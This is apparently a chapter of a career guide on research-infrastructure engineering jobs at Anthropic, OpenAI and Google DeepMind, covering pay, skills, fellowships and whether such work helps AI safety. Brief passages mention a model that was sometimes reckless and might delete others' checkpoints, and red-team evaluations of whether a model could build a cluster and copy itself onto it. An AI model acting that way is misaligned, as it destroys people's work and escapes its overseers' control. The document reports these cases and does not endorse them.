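OpenAI's closest equivalent is *Software Engineer, Research Developer Productivity*. The daily work is similar. The engineer maintains the systems that researchers and engineers use to build, test and deploy code, and OpenAI asks for experience with large shared codebases but not with research. The stated purpose is different, because the job is on the Fleet team, whose goal is "accelerating progress towards AGI", or artificial general intelligence. OpenAI says the team often works with others to speed up the development of new capabilities, and its description of the team doesn't mention safety research.

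OpenAI also has infrastructure engineers who work on very specific parts of its clusters. One result is MRC, a protocol for moving data between chips, which OpenAI uses in all of its largest clusters of Nvidia's GB200 chips. It has published the specification through an industry group so other developers can use it. An engineer on a project like this may therefore speed up OpenAI's competitors too.

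Google DeepMind spreads this work over several teams, many of which serve Gemini. The *Software Engineer, Training Infrastructure* job, advertised in 2025 and since closed, was on a team of about ten people who joined high-priority research projects and improved their tools, mainly for reinforcement learning. The *Software Engineer, Gemini Data Tooling* job is on a team that builds tools for training data and evaluations and aims to help researchers develop and improve Gemini quickly. In June 2026, DeepMind was also hiring an engineer for a broader job, building internal tools and AI platforms for teams across the lab, from research to operations.

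Google DeepMind's hiring requirements vary a lot. The training infrastructure team wanted a proven record building large systems for deep learning research, which would exclude most programmers. Google's *Research Engineer, DeepMind* (2026) has "research" in its title but requires only a degree or equivalent experience, eight years of Python and experience with large-scale infrastructure.

| Company and job | Main experience requested | Base salary |
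|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Research Infrastructure | Leading large distributed-systems projects | $405,000–625,000 |
| Anthropic: Research Tools | 5 years, mostly building full applications | $300,000–405,000 |
| Anthropic: Sandboxing | 5 years of large-scale backend systems | $300,000–405,000 |
| Anthropic: Infrastructure | 6 years, including leading a large project or team | $300,000–405,000 |
| OpenAI: Research Developer Productivity | Large shared codebases, automated testing | $230,000–325,000 |
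| OpenAI: Productivity, Training Runtime | No minimum stated | $230,000–385,000 |
| Google DeepMind: Training Infrastructure (2025) | 8 years, plus deep learning research systems | $189,000–350,000 |
| Google: Research Engineer, DeepMind | 8 years of Python, plus large-scale infrastructure | $262,000–365,000 |

Anthropic is the only one of the three companies that lists safety research among the purposes of these jobs. This is only weak evidence that its infrastructure engineers do more for safety. Anthropic recruits many people who worry about AI risk, so it has an obvious reason to mention safety research. And OpenAI's safety researchers presumably depend on the same build and test systems as the rest of the company.

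### The upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of jobs

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on how the company uses Claude in its own work, describes a serious infrastructure failure. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time until it found the cause, an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The investigation took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days.

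Environment settings are values that a program reads when it starts, such as where to find its data. A debugging flag typically makes the program record extra detail or run extra checks, and is usually harmless. A training job can pick up settings from the cluster, the team's shared scripts and the researcher's own files. If an upgrade changes how the program handles one of these settings, the researcher sees a crash in code that nobody on the team has changed.

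The engineer finds the cause mostly by elimination, changing one thing, restarting a job, waiting to see whether it crashes and writing down the result. A job that works after a change may have worked by luck, so the engineer also needs to reproduce the crash. If switching the flag on always causes the crash and switching it off always prevents it, the engineer can safely send the fix to everyone.

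Engineers also try to stop such failures from spreading. They can apply an upgrade to a few computing jobs first, then to a few hundred, and halt the rollout if more jobs crash than usual. Anthropic expects its infrastructure engineers to design reviews of past incidents so that the systems "never fail the same way twice". This work protects safety researchers as well as capabilities researchers, since one bad upgrade can stop both groups' experiments.

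This was one incident, chosen by the company that sells Claude, and the two to three days is an estimate of something that didn't happen. Anthropic's wider figures are consistent with it. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at the company reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the successes, which is a reason for some caution about the exact number. These figures also don't measure how much research as a whole speeds up.

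Claude did the elimination in this case, but an engineer still had to notice the pattern, give Claude access and decide whether to trust the fix. The work is moving towards such decisions, and towards problems that AI creates. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a test on old code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

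OpenAI has had to rebuild systems for similar reasons. Its engineers use Codex, the company's coding agent, to work on many changes at once. According to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Developer Productivity*, the system storing the code must therefore handle more simultaneous work, and tests must give fast, reliable results. OpenAI built a new storage system called Pando, with help from Codex, and now uses it for its main codebase.

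An agent with access to a whole cluster can also do a lot of damage. If it were as reckless as Claude Mythos 5 sometimes was, it might delete someone's checkpoints to free up space for a crashed job. Infrastructure engineers have to decide what an agent may change without asking, keep a record of what it does, and make its changes easy to undo. These are old problems in computing, but solving them for AI agents is close to safety work, even on a team whose stated purpose is speed.

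The job may also become more solitary. One Anthropic employee recalled that colleagues used to ask each other for help getting a script running, and that each small favour made them more aware of one another. They now ask Claude instead. An engineer who hopes to get to know safety researchers by fixing their problems may have fewer chances.

### Whose requests come first

Researchers who share infrastructure compete for chips and for engineers' time. None of the three companies publishes its rules for dividing these between safety and capabilities research. The public evidence consists of job advertisements, interviews and accounts from unnamed employees.

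A typical scheduler gives each team a quota of chips and each job a priority. Urgent jobs can interrupt less urgent ones, and teams can borrow chips that others aren't using. The engineers who run the scheduler have some influence over details, such as how long a small job can wait before its priority rises, but executives make the large decisions. According to Exame, Brockman called allocating compute the hardest problem at OpenAI and said two of the company's research leaders decide where research compute goes.

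Google has a formal process for allocating compute, but its co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it to favour projects he thinks are important, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. The article also reports that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. If the head of the lab couldn't get the compute he wanted, an infrastructure engineer is unlikely to change the allocation much.

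Customers also compete with researchers for compute. When OpenAI's image generator became unexpectedly popular in March 2025, the company moved a lot of compute from research to the product. Brockman described this as "sacrificing the future for the present", according to Gizmodo.

The best-documented case involving safety research is OpenAI's promise to give its short-lived Superalignment team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by 2023, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received this allocation. It got far less, through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. The case is two years old, and Brockman has since said that a large amount of compute went into safety and alignment work on the company's Astra model. Without knowing what share that was, outsiders can't tell whether safety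 researchers now do better.

These allocations determine how much a safety team gains from a faster tool. Suppose the team has enough compute for ten experiments a week, but its researchers only have time to set up five. A tool that halves the set-up time would let them run all ten. If the team only has compute for five, the same tool would give its researchers more time to think, but they couldn't run any more experiments. A capabilities team with compute to spare would get the full benefit.

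Engineers' time matters in a similar way, because a shared team will usually have more requests than it can handle. A sensible way to choose is by how many people each request would help. Under that rule, safety researchers gain from anything everyone needs, such as faster tests, but their unusual requests will tend to get lower priority because they help fewer people. For example, most researchers outside interpretability have little use for tools that copy activations. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by giving its interpretability team its own infrastructure engineers.

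In its training infrastructure listing, Google DeepMind told applicants they would "align to Gemini priorities", an unusually clear hint about which work comes first. A safety project could count as one of those priorities, but the engineer wouldn't decide that. Anthropic's Research Productivity listing has no equivalent statement. An applicant could ask which teams made the last ten requests the group completed, and what happened to safety researchers' compute jobs the last time chips ran short.

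Even good answers may not apply to the job the applicant ends up with. Anthropic assigns infrastructure engineers to teams only after their interviews, based on their interests and the company's needs. So somebody who wants to support safety researchers should settle which team they will join, and who its main users are, before accepting the offer.

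## Skills, hiring and training

In 2021, Andy Jones of Anthropic suggested a test for engineers who were unsure whether they were good enough to work on AI safety. The test was whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch, the free software that many researchers use to build and train neural networks. Jones thought that anyone who could change PyTorch successfully could probably do the same with Anthropic's internal code, which was close to what the company's staff did all day. Safety teams were short of good engineers, so Jones advised people who passed to apply immediately.

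Anthropic required only that candidates be great software engineers and easy to get on with. Experience with distributed systems or machine-learning papers was welcome, but several of its engineers had little or none. Jones also asked people what they thought about AI and the future, and hoped for a careful answer. Anthropic still does something similar by asking on its application form why candidates want to work there. It tells them that it values the answer highly and that great answers are often 200–400 words long.

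The coding question has aged less well. A coding agent can now write many such changes with little help, so you can learn less about a person from a finished change. A more useful question today might be whether you could tell when the agent's change was wrong. For example, a fix to PyTorch might pass every test and still make training slightly less accurate, and an engineer who didn't understand the code would have no reason to suspect it.

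### What expertise adds when Claude writes the code

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and interviewed 53 of them, for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). Respondents used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. They tended to delegate tasks that were dull, self-contained or easy to check, and kept design decisions and anything that depended on knowing what the organisation needed. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that somebody with less experience might have accepted. The engineer described it as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a very talented junior engineer.

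Claude also helped people work outside their specialty. A backend engineer used it to build a complicated user interface that surprised the company's designers, and safety researchers used it to chart their data. Not knowing a particular language or framework is therefore less of a problem for a programmer than it was in 2021.

The survey dates from August 2025, when staff were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Current models are much stronger, so staff can almost certainly delegate more now. The reasons engineers gave for not delegating a task are probably less out of date than the percentages. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply.

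Several engineers feared losing the knowledge they gain by solving problems by hand. An engineer who traces a difficult bug reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug, but learns how the system works by reading it. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so the engineer doesn't learn this. Another employee used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks Claude how to use it, and can no longer recall the details in conversation.

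Anthropic calls the resulting difficulty the "paradox of supervision". Checking Claude's work takes the same coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude. Claude diagnosed the cluster failure in two hours, but an engineer who had never traced such a crash would have struggled to judge the fix. Some staff occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay in practice. Others weren't worried, and one thought the old skills would come back if needed.

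Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines customers rather than staff, using about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

A model rated each user's expertise at the specific task in the session. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counted as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules an accounting script had to enforce and noticed when it broke one. The model also judged whether each session had achieved what the user wanted, as confirmed by hard evidence such as passing tests. Novices had this confirmed success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for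 users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

Knowing how to program made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

Part of the gap between novices and experts probably comes from how Anthropic measured it. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, and a user who asks for tests is more likely to have passing tests at the end. But novices also did worse on a looser measure that didn't require such evidence. They at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for users rated intermediate or above. Anthropic couldn't see whether people went on to use the code.

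Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. This suggests that a working knowledge of machine learning is worth a few months' study for a programmer from another industry, even one with no prospect of becoming an expert. Ten years of keeping large systems running also builds expertise that helps in directing an agent.

### Skills in the job listings

Most infrastructure jobs call for experience with distributed systems. In a cluster of thousands of machines, some are always failing, and an engineer who has dealt with such failures before will design for them from the start. OpenAI asks for this experience in its *Software Engineer, Infrastructure* listing, along with Linux and Kubernetes, a common program for managing software across many machines. That job mainly supports ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products, but research clusters need much the same skills.

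Almost all the job listings mention Python, because researchers write most of their experiments in it. Anthropic's interpretability team accepts engineers whose best language is Rust, Go or Java if they are also productive in Python. Some jobs also require a faster language. For its *Software Engineer, Infrastructure Analytics Platform* role, OpenAI asks for experience with Rust or C++, including performance profiling (measuring where a program uses time and memory). Anthropic prefers interpretability engineers with experience in performance work but doesn't require it.

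Debugging matters more than its brief mentions in job listings suggest. OpenAI's *Research Infrastructure Engineer, Training Systems* describes faults that could be in Python code, PyTorch, graphics chips, the network or storage. The company wants people who enjoy working from evidence such as logs and minimal programs that reproduce a fault. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* adds failures that involve the model's behaviour or its training data. That role is for strong generalists who have experience with some layer of machine-learning infrastructure.

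Senior jobs also require people who can take a vague problem and decide what to build. Anthropic makes this a minimum qualification for its Research Infrastructure job, and OpenAI wants applicants for its analytics job to be able to explain how they have done this before. Applicants should prepare an example, including what they decided not to build.

Other skills are specific to particular jobs. Anthropic's research tools engineers need web technologies such as React and TypeScript, and enough product sense to work out what researchers would use. For building evaluations, *How to be an AI Safety Research Engineer* recommends Inspect, a library made for the purpose. For interpretability, it recommends TransformerLens, which gives access to a model's activations, and a deep understanding of the transformer, the design behind most language models. It also treats linear algebra as essential,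 though an engineer who only maintains the scheduler could probably manage with less.

| Company and job | Years of experience | Main requirements | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Research Infrastructure | No fixed number | Distributed systems in production; leading ambiguous projects | Infrastructure for machine learning |
| Anthropic: Interpretability | 5–10+ | Python; learning unfamiliar systems quickly | Performance work; PyTorch or JAX |
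| Anthropic: Research Tools | 5+ | Full web applications; tools for technical users | Machine learning; research software |
| OpenAI: Infrastructure | 4+, with 2+ leading large projects or teams | Distributed systems or developer infrastructure | None listed |
| Google DeepMind: AGI Safety and Alignment | 3 | Working with research teams | Safety research; training large models |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Mitigations, London | 5 | Software design; testing, maintaining or launching products | Graduate degree; language models |

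Some requirements in this table are firmer than others. Google separates minimum qualifications from preferred ones, and it is safest to assume that the minimums are firm. Anthropic also separates the two for Research Infrastructure, but the "main requirements" for its interpretability and tools jobs come from lists headed "You may be a good fit if you". It encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, so someone with four years of excellent work could reasonably apply for an Anthropic job that mentions five.

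Minimum requirements at Google DeepMind vary widely, even within safety work. *Research Engineer, Responsibility Engineering, DeepMind* (2026) requires eight years in machine learning or large-scale software, including three with tools such as PyTorch. For a job on loss of control, DeepMind (2026) required five years of experience and previous work in frontier AI research and development, which rules out nearly everyone from another industry. The London safeguards job in the table had no such condition, although another advertisement for the same kind of work did. Applicants who fall short may want to check whether the company is advertising a similar job elsewhere.

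### Applying directly

An engineer who already has the skills can apply directly. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff joined without machine-learning experience. About half have PhDs, and some never went to college. The figures don't show how many of the people who joined without that experience work on safety, or whether their share is as high among recent hires.

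Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in engineering interviews. Engineers also do a lot of research there, and every Anthropic paper has engineers as co-authors. Candidates write code live in interviews. They may look things up, but should know basic syntax well enough not to lose time. The company suggests putting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of a CV. It gives no feedback on interviews, and rejected candidates normally wait 12 months before reapplying.

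80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* also tells strong software engineers that they could apply now for jobs contributing to experimental research, even without a machine learning background. That is good advice for many interpretability and tools jobs, but too optimistic for alignment teams like Anthropic's, which ask for some research experience.

Robert Heaton works on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. In *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, Heaton (2025) calls evaluations the best job in the world for generalist engineers interested in AI. The team's engineers spend half their time building reliable systems for unusual problems and the other half on questions such as how much text a model would have to produce to build a computing cluster and copy itself onto it. They also build software that gets the best possible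 performance out of each model.

Heaton works from London, has two children, and goes to San Francisco a couple of times a year. His arrangement is encouraging for mid-career engineers who can't move to California. But the post is a recruitment advertisement, and Heaton doesn't explain how he got the job or what he did before it.

### Moving from another team

Some people reach safety work by changing teams. Alex Irpan moved from robotics to AI safety at Google DeepMind in 2024. In *Switching to AI Safety*, Irpan (2024) recalls first considering the move about three years earlier. Irpan's team then won the MIT Mystery Hunt, a puzzle competition whose winners have to write the next one. Writing it took all of 2022, and recovering from the work took much of 2023.

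Irpan changed fields partly for personal reasons, including curiosity about whether it was possible. Having a safety net in case the move failed also helped. Irpan was already an AI researcher, so the change was much smaller than it would be for a programmer who has never trained a model.

A transfer has advantages for an engineer too. Safety researchers may already know the engineer's work, and the engineer already knows the company's code. But an engineer who accepts a job that mainly serves capabilities work, expecting to transfer later, may not get the chance. None of the three companies publishes how many engineers move to safety teams, or how long they wait. An applicant with this plan would benefit from asking to speak to someone who has made the move.

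### Courses and fellowships

ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches programmers the machine learning they need for safety work. Participants build and train small models, study their internals, and learn reinforcement learning and evaluations. In the last week they do their own project. In MATS, a longer research fellowship, each fellow works with a mentor from a company or research organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI also run fellowships.

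| Programme | Length | Latest intake | Jobs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report*, May–June 2026 | 5 weeks | 571 applicants, 26 finishers | 6 finishers had safety jobs lined up, all from before the course |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | About 2,200 applicants, 120 offers | About 80% of all alumni work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic full-time |
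| OpenAI (2026), Safety Fellowship | About 5 months | No figure given | First cohort finishes in February 2027 |

ARENA's figures can't show that the course gets people jobs, because they come from surveys on the final day, which is too early to tell. Besides the six with jobs lined up, six people were in hiring processes at the end, and two of those opportunities came directly from attending. The *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report*, on the course that ended in February 2026, lists four participants in hiring processes, one as a direct result of the course.

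The course has also become harder for working programmers to enter. Applications rose from about 370 to 571 between the two courses. The number of participants with over a year's experience as software engineers fell from 7 of 29 to 4 of 26, and only one person was working as a software engineer when they joined. Doctoral students and graduates took many of the places. These groups are small, so the next one could easily have a different mix of backgrounds.

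People who don't get a place on ARENA can study its curriculum at home. The latest participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them about ten weeks. One thought the main benefit of ARENA was structure and motivation rather than faster learning. Someone who can keep to a timetable could therefore get much of the technical benefit without taking five weeks off work, though they would miss the chance to make contacts.

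MATS is less suited to an ordinary programmer. For its experimental research track in summer 2026, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The technical part included software engineering, worth 10.5% of the total score, and machine-learning engineering, worth 17.5%. An outstanding programmer with no research experience would be at a serious disadvantage even before mentors chose between the remaining candidates.

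MATS has a good placement record, but it starts with people who were likely to do well anyway. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives the 80% figure and counts 446 fellows over four years. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, an earlier announcement, reported more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organisations, including Britain's AI Security Institute, but didn't give a separate count for the three companies. In a voluntary alumni survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, and 21 with getting them a reference from their mentor. The programme therefore seems to help partly by giving employers a reason to trust an applicant.

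Not all MATS alumni stay in safety work. The 2024 *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists two who were working on pretraining at Anthropic, one of whom was also working on alignment. MATS is expanding to three fellowships a year, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

Anthropic's fellowship is probably the better choice for a programmer who wants to try research. Applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning, and USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) describes strong Python as the main technical requirement. Fellows choose from projects that Anthropic's researchers propose, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. The program has separate tracks for reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems, so applicants who want safety work should check which track they are applying for.

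More than a third of past fellows have joined Anthropic full-time, which is a high rate, and the company says they joined to work on AI safety. It doesn't publish the number of applicants, so outsiders can't tell how selective the programme is. Fellows give up four months of ordinary employment with no promise of a job afterwards. Applying directly is simpler for an experienced engineer who already qualifies for an infrastructure job.

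OpenAI's fellowship is a pilot for outside researchers and engineers. Fellows get mentors, a stipend and computing support, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or dataset. They don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they won't learn the tools its engineers use every day. Google DeepMind's researchers mentor MATS fellows, but the company has no comparable public record of fellows it later hired.

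### The shortage of junior openings

New graduates have a harder time getting hired than experienced programmers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only about four of the jobs (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. Anthropic's job board, counted separately, had a similar share of early-career openings.

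The count is rough. A job counts as open to beginners if its title includes a word such as "junior" or "fellow", or if its description asks for no more than two years' experience. Only 11 of the 69 descriptions specified years of experience, with a median of four, so some of the rest may be open to a talented graduate. The sample includes managers and chiefs of staff as well as engineers. Still, the shortage of beginner jobs looks real, and Anthropic doesn't offer internships either.

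Coding agents may be making it even harder for new graduates to get hired, since staff now give Claude the small, easily checked tasks that a team would once have given them. A single day's job listings can't show whether this has reduced hiring. Anthropic's interviews suggest junior staff learn differently now. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked fewer questions, but thought they were getting better answers and learning faster from Claude. Another said that someone early in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving instead of accepting whatever the model produced.

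For a new graduate, a fellowship is therefore often the most realistic way in, despite the competition. The alternative is to spend a few years at an ordinary software company, preferably on a team that runs large systems and lets junior engineers fix them when they break.

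## The case for any strong engineering job at a careful company

The most permissive answer to a job offer is that almost any strong engineering job is worth taking if the company is careful. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. AI safety research now depends on experiments with large models.
2. Those experiments need large, reliable software systems.
3. A shortage of good engineers therefore holds back safety research.
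4. A careful company at the frontier can also reduce risk in ways that outsiders can't, for example by setting standards that its competitors copy.
5. So an engineer who makes such a company stronger reduces risk, even in a general job such as maintaining the scheduler.

### The engineering bottleneck

Jones set out the part about engineers in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021). The year before, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that was surprisingly good at a wide range of tasks. Jones thought GPT-3 wasn't necessarily dangerous but might already have some of the problems of later, more dangerous systems. If so, solving them in GPT-3 might help solve them later. Safety researchers, who had been able to do little more than predict what might go wrong, could now run experiments.

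The experiments needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom code, and few people in AI safety had worked on anything like that. Jones wrote that Anthropic would always like more researchers, but that a shortage of great engineers was what limited its safety work. Several other safety organisations had told Jones the same.

Jones also thought the line between researchers and engineers was disappearing. Even a prototype now took serious engineering, so it no longer worked well for researchers to write rough prototypes and hand them to engineers to clean up, as in an older kind of lab. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. At Anthropic, some of the purest engineers spent weeks studying how models improved during training, while one of the purest researchers spent a week rewriting a communication protocol. If Jones was right, a new engineer adds directly to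 a lab's research. Ought's *AI safety needs great product builders* (2022) later extended the claim to web developers, designers and product managers.

Some caution is sensible because Jones was recruiting for Anthropic, and people who are trying to hire engineers tend to notice a shortage of them. But the account fits what Anthropic's interpretability team described in 2024, when shuffling data held up its research for days, and Jones also advised applying to four other organisations.

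A bigger problem is that Anthropic has changed. In the summer of 2022 it had roughly 50 people and had not yet released a product, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, so almost any engineer was close to the research. At a company of 5,300, an engineer with the same job title might work on systems that mostly serve paying customers. Jones's argument was about engineers for safety experiments, and it supports taking a general job at a large company much less strongly.

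The shortage may also have eased. Jones later attributed it to a lack of awareness, too few people with experience of numerical and distributed systems, and Anthropic's very high standards. Awareness is no longer much of a problem, since MATS gets far more applicants than it can take. The other two causes could easily have persisted, because most of those applicants have never run a large cluster.

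### When Claude writes the software

In 2021, people wrote nearly all of a lab's code. By January 2026, some prominent engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had largely stopped writing code by hand, according to Fortune (2026). Claude had written all 49 changes that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, submitted in two days.

If Claude can write a million lines of code, a lab might need fewer engineers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in March 2025 that Anthropic might slow its hiring to avoid layoffs caused by automation, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Instead, the company kept growing fast, though many of the new jobs were in sales.

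The usual reply is that each engineer now directs and reviews much more work. When someone on X asked why Anthropic was advertising more than 100 development jobs if Claude wrote all the code, Cherny answered that people still had to prompt the models, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next, according to The Hans India's *As AI Writes Anthropic’s Code, Engineers Redefine Their Role*. In one case at Anthropic in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. If cases like this are common, one more good engineer could be worth more to a lab than in 2021.

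A new engineer adds most where the company lacks people to direct AI agents or check their work, because existing staff can also start more agents. In one experiment, two researchers spent about a week studying how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open safety problem. They closed about 23% of the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and decided how to score the results, but the agents designed every experiment.

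The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size commercial models, and most safety problems are harder to score. Still, a shortage of programmers clearly didn't limit that project. The bottleneck has probably moved towards choosing good problems, noticing when an agent's result is wrong and keeping the underlying systems running. Experienced engineers are well suited to keeping systems running, and often to noticing wrong results. There is therefore still a case for hiring them, though more for their judgement and experience than for their programming.

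Claude's judgement is also improving. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had its models propose the next step. Another copy of Claude rated the best model's proposal above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that an engineer shouldn't count on having better judgement than Claude for a whole career, though a test limited to researchers' mistakes doesn't show that Claude's judgement is already better than theirs.

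### What a careful company can do

For an engineer on a general team, the argument relies mostly on what the company does with its strength. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the organisation substantially updated in 2024, lists things that a responsible frontier company could do:

- set an example in safety practices and security
- do safety research on the most advanced models, especially if it shares the results
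- use its models defensively, for example in cybersecurity or safety research
- develop tests for danger, and warn people credibly if its own models fail them
- share safety findings with other companies, or even merge with them
- lobby for laws that reduce risk

A company can do some of these things only if it is at the frontier, and it can do the others better from there. 80,000 Hours reasons that if a company does them well, people who strengthen it are being very helpful, even if their jobs aren't about safety. The article links to a more detailed piece by Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

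There is decent evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising not to release models above certain capability levels without strong enough protections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI soon made the same commitment, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

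Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top" and says it works far better for a company at the frontier. As part of it, he asks candidates who accept a job because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. An infrastructure engineer could have a small effect this way before starting work. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem like a good cultural fit.

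Weaker standards can spread in the same way. The third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that the risks were under control. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. But if OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's lead in making promises, they may now feel freer to loosen them.

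Anthropic's best example of defensive use is Project Glasswing. In the project's first weeks, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, faster than people could fix them. Only a company with a very capable model could have done this. But building that model was capabilities work, and its skill at finding vulnerabilities would also be valuable to an attacker.

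Safety research gets only a small part of the benefit when Anthropic's research systems improve. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the company's AI research compute went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If an engineer's new scheduler made room for 100 more experiments of equal size, and Anthropic divided them in the same proportion, about six would be safety experiments. That week may not have been typical, and some valuable safety work needs little compute. Still, most of the case for a general engineering job has to come from the company's wider influence.

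### The industry with and without Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and left in November 2025 to help write Claude's constitution. In the essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith compares the AI industry with and without Anthropic and feels worse about the version without it. Carlsmith thinks the company is unusually likely to do the useful things that frontier companies can do, and that these outweigh its contribution to the AI race. Amodei makes a similar case, but there seems to be no equally detailed public argument for joining OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

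Carlsmith is less sure of this than he would like to be. A fair comparison should include what Anthropic's employees would do if the company didn't exist. Some would be strengthening a less careful competitor, but others might be at universities, government institutes or independent testing organisations. Carlsmith is also wary of stories in which Anthropic does the right thing even though it severely damages its business.

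The comparison is also of limited use to somebody with a job offer, because it concerns the whole company and one engineer would only make that company slightly stronger. Anthropic could be good for the world on balance and still gain little useful influence from a larger lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepts that a company can also raise safety standards from second place or joint first. If Anthropic already has most of the influence it needs, getting stronger would mainly speed up AI development, which is what critics of these companies worry about. An engineer who thinks Anthropic is about to fall behind has a better reason to join a general team.

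Carlsmith doesn't think his own decision depends on whether Anthropic is good overall, because his work on Claude's character could be useful either way. A general engineer can't say this as easily. Carlsmith says that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. That describes an engineer who speeds up the whole company very well, so if the company is making things worse, the engineer probably is too.

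### Trusting the leadership

80,000 Hours therefore advises people to avoid general jobs unless they trust a company's leaders and structures enough to "feel awesome" about it as a force for good. Believing Anthropic is more careful than its competitors isn't enough, because the least reckless company in a dangerous race could still do harm. *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a forum post introducing the updated advice, explains that events since 2023 made 80,000 Hours more worried about these companies.

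At Anthropic, this largely means trusting the seven founders. They jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to use it, according to Mint. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It can elect a majority of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This arrangement protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders much more than from its founders' mistakes.

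Anthropic's record gives reasons for both trust and doubt. In 2022 the company held back the first Claude, partly to avoid setting off a race, and probably gave up billions of dollars. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. More recently, Amodei has pointed to expensive biological safeguards, a delay to the Mythos model and support for California's AI safety law, SB 53. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's reasons for doubt include $500 billion in computing deals and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei admits that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but says its costly safety decisions far outweigh Calvin's examples.

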